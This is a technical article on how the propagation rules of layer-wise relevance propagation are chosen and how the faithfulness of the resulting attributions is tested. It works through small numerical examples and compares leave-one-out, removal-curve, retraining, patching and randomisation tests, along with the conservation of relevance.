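# How the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation are chosen, and when the choice costs faithfulness

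## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and what its rules decide

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. If a network classifies a photograph as a rooster, LRP gives each pixel a number for how much it added to or subtracted from the "rooster" score. A set of such numbers, one for each input feature or internal component, is called an attribution. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since extended it to recurrent networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

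LRP starts from the output score and splits it among the neurons one layer down, then splits each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on until every input has a share. The network's structure doesn't determine this split, so users have to choose a formula for each layer, called a propagation rule, and different rules give different attributions for the same output. People usually justify their choice by saying that the attribution conserves the total score, contains little noise, or is sparse. These properties are different from faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on, so faithfulness has to be checked separately for each rule and network.

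### The forward pass and the backward pass

A neuron takes the activations of the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In image networks that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, neuron $k$ computes

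$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of $j$ to $k$: it is what $j$ puts into $k$'s sum.

In the forward pass, LRP runs the network on the input and stores every activation. The user then picks the score to explain. For a classifier, this is normally the predicted class's score before the softmax (the last step, which turns scores into probabilities). It can also be the score of another class, such as the correct one when the network got the answer wrong. The chosen score becomes the relevance of its output neuron.

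The backward pass then goes down the layers. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik} + b_k}\, R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the upper layer, which is already known, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer below, which is computed next. The index $i$ runs over all the neurons that feed $k$. The fraction is the share of $R_k$ that goes to $j$, and the outer sum adds up what $j$ receives from every neuron it feeds. In this general version, $z_{jk}$ can be any measure of how much $j$ helped to make $k$ relevant. The plain contribution is the obvious choice, and using a different measure gives a different rule.

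Relevance passes back through the ReLU unchanged. Bach and colleagues point out that once $R_k$ is fixed, the nonlinear function has no further influence on how neuron $k$ divides it. The function does have an indirect influence, because it sets $a_k$, which helps determine how much relevance $k$ receives from above. Pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches, need little extra handling. If the layer keeps only the largest value in a patch, the neuron with that value receives all the relevance. If the layer averages the values, it is a linear layer with equal weights.

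Explaining a prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation takes roughly three times as long as a single forward pass, which is fast for an explanation method. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, timed it at 204 explanations per second on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Occlusion, which covers the image patch by patch and records how the output changes, produced 2.4 per second. Integrated gradients, which averages the network's gradient over many intermediate inputs, produced 5.8.

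### Why there is a choice to make

Bach and colleagues explicitly defined layer-wise relevance propagation as a set of constraints that more than one algorithm could satisfy. The two main constraints are that a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, and that the shares it passes down must add up to that relevance. The review by Samek and colleagues compares this to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction flows out again.

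A very small example shows how much these constraints leave open. Take one neuron with two inputs and no bias, computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1 = 10,\quad x_2 = 9.$$

The weights are 1 and −1, the contributions are 10 and −9, and the output is 1. Suppose this output is the score to explain, so the neuron's relevance is also 1. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to contributions. The first input gets $10/1 \times 1 = 10$ and the second gets $-9/1 \times 1 = -9$. The two scores add up to the neuron's relevance of 1, as they should.

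But one could also divide in proportion to the *size* of each contribution, ignoring its sign. Then the first input gets 10/19, about 0.53, and the second gets 9/19, about 0.47. Now $x_2$, which pulled the output down from 10 to 1, looks like nearly half of the reason for it. Bach and colleagues use this split as their counterexample because it satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems. They mention that one could narrow the choice by also requiring that, among positive contributions, a larger one never gets a smaller share, but this would not determine the exact values.

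So the rule has to be chosen on other grounds. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of attribution methods on physical systems, treats the choice of rule at each layer as a design decision that needs justification.

### The standard rules

Each rule in the table below gives the share of $R_k$ that neuron $j$ receives. A superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, and a superscript minus replaces positive numbers with zero. The sums in the first four rules include the bias, treated as an extra neuron with activation 1 and weight $b_k$.

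| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that goes to $j$ | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}$ | It divides relevance in proportion to contributions, treating positive and negative ones alike. |
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} \pm \varepsilon}$ | It adds a constant to the denominator, which absorbs part of the relevance. |
| Gamma | $\dfrac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}$ | It enlarges positive weights by a factor $1 + \gamma$ before dividing. |
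| Alpha-beta | $\alpha \dfrac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+} - \beta \dfrac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^-}$ | It handles positive and negative contributions separately, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ so that the total comes out right. |
| Flat | $\dfrac{1}{n}$ | It gives the same share to each of the $n$ neurons below, which lowers the resolution of the resulting heatmap. |
| $w^2$ (first layer) | $\dfrac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_i w_{ik}^2}$ | It divides by squared weights and ignores the value of the input; it suits inputs that can be any real number. |
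| $z^B$ (first layer) | $\dfrac{x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i (x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-)}$ | It measures each pixel $x_j$ against the lowest value $l_j$ and the highest value $h_j$ that the pixel can take. |

The sign in front of $\varepsilon$ matches the sign of the sum, so the constant always pushes the denominator away from zero. Bach and colleagues introduced the constant because relevance can otherwise grow without bound when the sum is tiny. They also wrote the alpha-beta rule with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ is the negative of the one in the table. Because papers differ in notation, comparing their parameter settings requires checking which convention each one uses.

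With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the alpha-beta rule divides relevance among positive contributions alone. The gamma rule approaches it as $\gamma$ grows. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues suggest trying this positive-only rule first on an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameter to tune.

The first layer gets its own rules because the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive activations. ReLU neurons guarantee this in the middle of a network, but input pixels can be negative after preprocessing. The example neuron shows how these first-layer rules differ from LRP-0. Its two weights have the same square, so the $w^2$ rule gives 0.5 to each input, as does the flat rule. For the $z^B$ rule, suppose both inputs can range from 0 to 10. The rule compares $x_1$, which has a positive weight, with its lowest possible value and gets 10. It compares $x_2$, which has a negative weight,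 with its highest possible value and gets $(9 - 10) \times (-1) = 1$. The scores are therefore 10/11 and 1/11. The second score is positive because $x_2$ suppresses the output slightly less than it could have. This is a meaningful quantity, but it differs from what LRP-0 measures when it gives the same input −9.

It is common to use different rules for different layers of a network, an assignment called a composite. The chapter's rooster example uses the epsilon rule for the two fully connected layers at the top and the positive-only rule for the convolutional layers below them.

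Some layers do not fit the table at all, because they multiply activations together, so there is no weighted sum to divide. This first came up with LSTMs, recurrent networks in which a "gate" between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal and thereby controls how much of it gets through. Say the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 2, so that the product is 1, and say its relevance is 1 as well. The chapter lists three published rules for this case:

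- give everything to the signal and nothing to the gate (1 and 0);
- divide in proportion to the two activations (0.8 and 0.2);
- divide equally (0.5 and 0.5).

All three rules conserve relevance exactly, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. In experiments on simulated tasks and real language data, the first rule was clearly better for standard LSTMs, though other rules can do better on some customised LSTMs.

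### LRP-0 is gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that LRP-0, the basic rule, reduces to gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. The basic rule therefore differs little from methods based on derivatives, although Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to them, with formulas that do not require the neurons to be differentiable.

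The argument takes a few lines. Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. At the output, relevance equals the score itself, so the factor there is 1. Let $z_k$ stand for the full sum inside neuron $k$, bias included. LRP-0 then says

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k c_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, c_k$$

and so the factor for neuron $j$ is

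$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, c_k.$$

Now look at the ratio $a_k / z_k$. If the ReLU is active, it passes its sum through unchanged and the ratio is 1. If it is inactive, $a_k$ is zero and so is the ratio. But 1 when active and 0 when inactive is precisely the derivative of a ReLU. The formula for $c_j$ is therefore the chain rule, the same recursion that computes gradients in training, and $c_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$. At the input layer this gives

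$$R_j = x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

For the example neuron the derivatives are 1 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 10 and −9, as before.

A slightly larger example illustrates the condition about biases. It keeps the example neuron and adds a second one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 4)$. The output is three times the first neuron plus two times the second. The neurons have activations 1 and 5, so the output is 13, and LRP-0 gives the neurons relevance 3 and 10. The first neuron passes 30 to $x_1$ and −27 to $x_2$. The second has contributions of 9 from $x_2$ and −4 from its bias, so it passes $9/5 \times 10 = 18$ to $x_2$ and assigns −8 to the bias. The input scores are therefore 30 for $x_1$ and $-27 + 18 = -9$ for $x_2$. The derivatives of the output are 3 and −1, so gradient times input gives the same scores.

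The input scores add up to 21, but the output was 13, because the remaining −8 is assigned to the bias. If the bias is left out of the denominator, the second neuron passes its whole relevance of 10 to $x_2$, and the input scores become 30 and −17. These add up to 13 but no longer equal gradient times input. In a network with biases, one therefore has to choose between scores that sum to the output and scores that equal gradient times input. This conflict does not arise without biases, since *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows that gradient times input sums exactly to the output of any bias-free ReLU network.

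The other condition concerns the activation function. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes software for computing attributions, states the equivalence for networks whose only activation function is the ReLU. The derivation requires the ratio $a_k / z_k$ to equal the activation function's derivative, which is not the case for tanh, a smooth function that levels off at 1. At $z_k = 2$ the ratio is about 0.48, while the derivative is about 0.07. LRP-0 in effect uses the average slope between zero and the neuron's current sum, while the gradient uses the slope at the current sum only. The first neural network that Bach and colleagues explained, a classifier of handwritten digits, used tanh, so the equivalence did not hold for it. It does hold for the ReLU networks that came to dominate image recognition. In those networks, tiny denominators also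 stop being a problem, because the sum in the denominator cancels against the activation in the relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the epsilon rule converges to gradient times input as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 adds no information to the gradient and shares its weaknesses, above all its noisiness in deep networks. The chapter by Samek and colleagues therefore advises keeping LRP-0 for simple functions such as the topmost layers. Every other rule deliberately departs from the gradient. For the gamma rule, the review by Samek and colleagues writes out the factors $c_j$ in the same way as above and obtains a modified chain rule, in which larger positive weights replace the true ones and a rescaling compensates for the enlargement. They accurately describe the result as both a smoothed gradient and a gradient biased toward positive values.

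### The criteria that guide the departures

Replacing the true derivative with something else requires a reason. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which uses LRP to find the components of a language model responsible for a given behavior, gives the usual reasons: sparsity, reduced noise and conservation of relevance. For these it cites *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the method that treats the choice of rule at each layer as a means to "high explanation quality".

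The criteria can favor different rules, and they do not all apply to the same layers. In ordinary linear layers, reducing noise and increasing sparsity are reasons to replace LRP-0. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule when both are wanted, and the gamma rule when positive contributions should count more than negative ones. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues give a practical reason for favoring positive contributions. The positive or negative effect of each pixel is hard to isolate in a stack of convolutional layers, so it makes more sense to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favoring positive contributions has that effect.

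LRP-0 already conserves relevance in linear and ReLU layers, apart from the relevance assigned to the biases, so conservation gives no reason to replace it there. The epsilon rule conserves less relevance than LRP-0. Conservation does motivate new rules for the attention and normalisation layers of transformers, where gradient times input can fail to conserve the total.

Rules can also be chosen without using any of the three criteria. Samek and colleagues note in their chapter that if a task comes with an objective measure of how good an explanation is, one can try many combinations of rules and parameters and keep the one that scores best. The rules chosen this way depend on which measure is used.

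## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate these two properties and warn that researchers often confuse them. A heatmap that highlights a rooster's comb is a plausible explanation of the output "rooster", but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the farmyard in the background instead.

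Asking people whether an explanation looks right only measures plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make people better at their work doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking explanations and reject the others. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

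They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because every explanation simplifies the model and so fails on some input. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input. This is good advice for LRP, since a neuron with two inputs is enough to produce a counterexample to any of the common rules.

### Predicting the effect of a change

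"How the model arrived at its output" is hard to measure directly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace it with something measurable, namely what happens when one intervenes on the model by changing its input or its internal activations. Their definition has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

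$$|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the observed change in the output after the intervention, and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ is the change expected from the scores alone. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the altered states. Otherwise the observed change may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so an input with a masked word is normal for it. Most networks explained with LRP have had no comparable training. For example, an image classifier has usually seen only complete photographs.

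The authors use this definition to argue for building interpretability into training, as they do with their own model, rather than explaining ordinary networks afterwards. One can use the definition without accepting that conclusion. It makes faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, so the same attribution can be faithful for small changes to the input and unfaithful for large ones.

Testing the faithfulness of LRP requires deciding what its scores predict. Relevance is a share of the output, but the constraints that define LRP don't imply that removing a pixel with relevance 3 will lower the output by 3. The tests below therefore add an assumption about removal. Some assume that a feature's relevance equals the effect of removing it, while others assume only that removing more relevant features lowers the output more.

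### Leave-one-out effects

The most direct test is to remove one feature, run the model again and record the difference:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. A positive effect means that the feature was raising the output. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use these effects as their reference for judging LRP. They hide one word at a time from a language model, or set one pixel at a time to zero, and then calculate the correlation between the effects and the LRP scores. This takes one forward pass per feature, which for an image of 224 by 224 pixels means 50,176 passes. That cost is a good reason to want LRP scores as a substitute.

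For a linear function without a bias, LRP-0 scores equal the leave-one-out effects. A single ReLU can break this equality. The example neuron from the previous section computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 9$, so its output is 1. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-9) = 0$, so its effect is $1 - 0 = 1$. Setting $x_2$ to zero gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(10) = 10$, so its effect is $1 - 10 = -9$.

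| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | −9 | −8 |
| LRP-0 | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Positive-only rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Split by size, ignoring sign | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |

LRP-0 gives the correct effect for $x_2$ but overstates the effect of $x_1$ by a factor of ten. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the neuron's sum by 10, but the output falls by only 1 because it can't go below zero. The positive-only rule gives the correct effect for $x_1$ but leaves out the effect of $x_2$ completely.

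LRP-0 looks much better when the intervention is smaller. Suppose we lower $x_1$ by 5%, from 10 to 9.5. LRP-0 predicts that the output will fall by 5% of $x_1$'s relevance, which is 0.5, and it does. LRP-0 also correctly predicts that lowering $x_2$ by 5% will raise the output by 0.45. The positive-only rule predicts a fall of only 0.05 in the first case and no change in the second.

A measure called infidelity turns such comparisons into a single number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give it as

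$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ lists the amounts subtracted from each feature and $\phi$ holds the scores per unit of input. The formula averages the squared gap between predicted and observed changes over whatever interventions the user selects. If these are the two full removals, LRP-0 and the positive-only rule tie at 40.5, because each is off by 9 on one of the two inputs. If they are the two 5% reductions, LRP-0 scores a perfect 0 and the positive-only rule about 0.2. The choice of interventions decides whether one rule beats the other.

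The main objection to leave-one-out effects is that they miss redundancy. Take a neuron that outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 5. Removing either input leaves the output at 5, so both effects are zero, even though the output depends only on these inputs. Leave-one-out effects can also overcount when inputs need each other. You et al. give the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4. The product is 24, and removing any factor brings it to zero, so each factor has an effect of 24 and the effects add up to 72. No attribution whose scores sum to the output can match them, so in a case like this a mismatch with leave-one-out effects is not necessarily a fault in the propagation rule. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to an assumption behind heatmaps in general, which they decline to endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently.

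### Removal curves

One can partly address redundancy by removing features cumulatively. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divide an image into small regions and rank them by relevance. They destroy the most relevant region, record the class score, then destroy the next region as well, and so on. If the attribution has found what the network depends on, the score should fall quickly. They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

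$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A larger area means the score falls faster. In the experiments, each removal replaced a region of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, and 100 removals covered 15.7% of the image.

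One can also remove the least relevant regions first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible. The area between the two curves combines both tests:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{least\ first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{most\ first}}\big) \right\rangle$$

The cumulative procedure detects an effect that leave-one-out misses in the neuron that outputs the larger of two equal inputs. Removing the first input doesn't change the output, but removing the second as well reduces it to zero.

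Removal curves are limited in a different way, because they use only the order of the scores. For the example neuron, LRP-0, the positive-only rule and the split by size all rank $x_1$ above $x_2$. Removing $x_1$ first takes the output from 1 to 0, where it stays, so the area over the curve is $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3$ for all three rules. Removing $x_2$ first takes the output from 1 to 10 and then to 0, so the area between the two curves is also the same for all three, at 10/3. The split by size therefore does as well as LRP-0, although it gets the sign of $x_2$ wrong. A good removal curve shows that a rule put the features in a useful order, but it is little evidence that the scores have the right signs or sizes.

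A steep curve can also be hard to interpret. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients and found that the score fell faster at first than with LRP. In one photograph of a dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the class score, although the picture looked almost intact. They describe this as building an adversarial example, an input with small changes that fool the network. I think the dispute is partly about what question the test should answer, since the network's output did depend on those pixels.

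### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. If 5 replaces $x_2$ in the example neuron, the effect of $x_2$ is −4 instead of −9. For photographs, Samek and colleagues compared four replacements in their 2015 experiments. Blurring a region or filling it with an average colour lowered the class score only slowly. Two kinds of random colour produced a much larger gap between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves, which they took as a sign that random colours remove information more effectively.

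But random colours also make an image look unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can lower the score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on images damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information needed, so the original network's accuracy fell largely because the images were unfamiliar.

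Their remedy, called remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in all of them with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial task with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, to show the benefit of retraining. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top, and removed them in that order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

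Retraining is a problem because it produces a different model. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a caption in the corner of the photograph. A faithful attribution highlights the caption. When the caption is removed, the new network learns to recognise the horse itself and does just as well, so the attribution appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant features are a problem. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) also warns that correlated features can make the results wrong.

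Retraining also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone brought one method's ROAR result level with the two best methods in the comparison. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD, an alternative that takes less computation because it avoids retraining. This bias matters when comparing propagation rules because some, such as the flat rule, blur the heatmap by design.

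### Activation patching

The same idea works inside a network. Activation patching replaces the activation of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, with the value it takes on a second input $x'$:

$$\mathrm{AP}_j = f(x) - f\big(x;\ a_j \leftarrow a_j(x')\big)$$

Researchers usually pick two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two sentences with different names. They run the network on both and store the activations, then run it again on one input, $x$, with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. Because the inputs differ in only one respect, the effect on the output shows which components carry that difference.

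The two-neuron network from the previous section, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 4)$, had an output of 13 for $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 9$, with activations of 1 and 5 and LRP-0 relevances of 3 and 10. These relevances are also the exact effects of setting each activation to zero. A second input, with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 6$, gives activations of 4 and 2. Patching the first neuron with its activation from the second input raises the output from 13 to 22, an effect of −9. Patching only the second neuron lowers the output from 13 to 7, an effect of 6.

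The first neuron thus has a relevance of 3 and a patching effect of −9, and both numbers are correct. It adds 3 to the output compared with having an activation of zero, but 9 less than it would on the second input. LRP scores can be expected to match patching effects only after one adjusts them to measure the same difference, for example by multiplying each neuron's relevance per unit of activation by the difference between its two activations. Here that gives $3 \times (1 - 4) = -9$ and $2 \times (5 - 2) = 6$, which match the patching effects.

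Patching has an advantage over zeroing because it uses a value the component really produces. The combination of that value with the other activations may still be new to the network, so validity remains a concern. Redundancy is also a concern, since a second component may carry the same information and hide the effect of patching the first.

### Comparison with a known ground truth

All of these tests use a model's responses to infer what it depends on. In their review, Samek and colleagues consider it generally impossible to use the simpler test of comparing an attribution with the correct answer, because an expert would have to understand how the network decides in order to write that answer down.

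What one often does have is the location of the right evidence. If people have drawn a box around the dog in each photograph, one can check whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside it, a test known as the pointing game. Or one can take the set $T$ of highest-scoring pixels and measure its overlap with the set $G$ of pixels in the box:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T \cup G|}$$

The value is 1 if the sets coincide and 0 if they have no pixel in common. The measure is weak because it assumes that the model uses the right evidence. If a classifier recognises dogs by their leashes, a faithful attribution falls outside the box and scores badly. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human labels in tests of faithfulness for this reason, and add that we should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Artificial tasks such as CLEVR-XAI, which consists of questions about computer-generated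 scenes, make the assumption more believable, since a model that answers accurately has few other clues to use.

Sarpong and Commey describe a better test for text classifiers, developed by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and verify that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. This way, they measure the model's reliance on the word instead of assuming it, although a method that finds one obvious word may not find subtler evidence.

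Complete knowledge of a model can establish which features matter, but how much each one matters depends on the intervention one has in mind. We know exactly what the example neuron computes, yet it is still open whether $x_1$ should get a score of 10 or 1.

### Randomising the model's weights

The last test changes the model and leaves the input alone. Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey summarise, proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from layer to layer. One then computes a new attribution for the same image and measures how similar it is to the old one:

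$$s\big(R(f, x),\ R(\tilde f, x)\big)$$

where $\tilde f$ is the randomised network and $s$ is a similarity measure, such as a rank correlation. The similarity should be low. If the heatmap barely changes after randomisation has destroyed what the network learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Some heatmaps survive because they mostly trace the edges in the image, which look the same to any network. This test is behind the main criticism of positive-only rules.

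Passing this test is only weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. An attribution made of new random numbers for each network would pass, because it would change completely whenever the network changed. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient. The test also doesn't measure the size of an error, so it can't be used to choose between two rules that both pass.

### Why a claim about faithfulness has to name its test

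These tests often disagree, so it matters which one a researcher uses. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, and the method that came first on one measure often came last on another. In a study of LRP on a set of movie reviews, You and colleagues found that leave-one-out effects and removal curves favoured different rules for transformers.

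The example neuron shows why this can happen without anyone making a mistake. LRP-0 perfectly predicts the effect of small changes but not the effect of removing $x_1$ entirely. The positive-only rule predicts the effect of that removal correctly but gives $x_2$ no relevance. Anyone who calls either rule unfaithful therefore has to say which test it failed, what replaced the removed features, and how large the change was.

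## Conservation of relevance

Conservation is the one criterion that Bach and colleagues built into the definition of layer-wise relevance propagation. It requires the total relevance to stay the same from the output back to the input. The requirement can apply to a single neuron, a layer or the whole network.

### From one neuron to the whole network

Let $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ be the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $j$ in the layer below. A neuron conserves relevance if the shares it passes down add up to its own relevance:

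$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k$$

A layer conserves relevance if the total relevance of its inputs equals the total relevance of its outputs. A network conserves relevance if the relevances of its inputs add up to the output $f(x)$.

If every neuron conserves relevance, every layer does too. The relevance of $j$ is the sum of the shares it receives, and sums can be taken in either order:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_k \sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k$$

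Repeating this step from the output down to the input gives $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$.

The argument assumes that each layer feeds only the next one, but many modern networks have connections that skip layers. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves the same result for any network without loops. For each hidden neuron, the relevance it receives minus the relevance it passes down is zero. When these differences are added up over all hidden neurons, each connection between two hidden neurons appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining terms show that the relevance leaving the output equals the relevance arriving at the inputs. The proof treats each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1, so the total at the inputs includes the relevance of the biases.

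But a network can conserve relevance overall without conserving it at each neuron, since rescaling the scores is enough to correct the total. The two-neuron network from the first section had an output of 13, and gradient times input gave its inputs scores of 30 and −9, which add up to 21. Multiplying both scores by 13/21 gives about 18.6 and −5.6, which add up to 13. Rescaling works for any attribution whose total isn't zero. If the factor is positive, the features stay in the same order, so the removal curves, which use only that order, don't change. Getting the total right therefore can't improve an attribution on those tests. Conservation can only help there if enforcing it at individual neurons changes how relevance is divided between features.

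### The case for conservation

Conservation is attractive mainly because it lets each score be read as a share of the output. If the output is 13 and the scores add up to 13, a score of 6.5 represents half of the output. Without a fixed total, one can say that one pixel scored twice as much as another, but not whether either matters much.

Requiring conservation at each neuron also helps prevent errors in how relevance is passed through the middle of the network. Gibaru and Nyiri found such an error in the usual form of the alpha-beta rule. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the rule assigns twice a neuron's relevance to its positive contributions and subtracts the neuron's relevance once from its negative ones. If a neuron has no negative contributions, implementations drop the subtraction. In their example, a neuron with relevance 12 therefore passes down 24, and the relevance of the network's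 inputs totals 18 even though its output is 6. They fix this by using the positive-only rule at such neurons, which brings the total back to 6.

Some researchers go further and treat conservation as a condition that any valid explanation must meet. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, take this position. The chapter by Samek and colleagues makes a weaker claim. It lists conservation as one of three measurable aspects of an explanation that relate to faithfulness:

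- **Conservation.** The scores add up to approximately the output.
- **Dependence on both model and input.** A feature can be present in two images but used by the model in only one of them, and its score should reflect this.
- **Signed relevance.** Positive scores mark evidence for the output and negative scores mark evidence against it. For a classifier that detects urban scenes, buildings should score positively and trees negatively.

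For a linear model, the contributions $w_i x_i$ have all three properties, while the weights alone have none because they are the same for every input. The chapter notes that the field has no accepted set of axioms for explanations, and it doesn't offer the list as a complete definition.

Conservation fixes only the *net* total of the relevance scores, so individual scores can be much larger than the output. For example, LRP-0 can give scores of 10 and −9 to the inputs of a neuron whose output is 1. These scores add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 19. In deep networks the effect can grow from layer to layer. When Gibaru and Nyiri applied their repaired alpha-beta rule to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern image classifier, the scores added up to the output, as conservation requires. But their absolute values added up to 21 times the output in the median image, so such scores can't be read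 as shares in the everyday sense.

### What to do with the biases

The chapter requires only approximate conservation because of the biases. As in the two-neuron network, one can either keep the biases' relevance separate or leave the biases out of the denominator, which in effect divides their relevance among the inputs.

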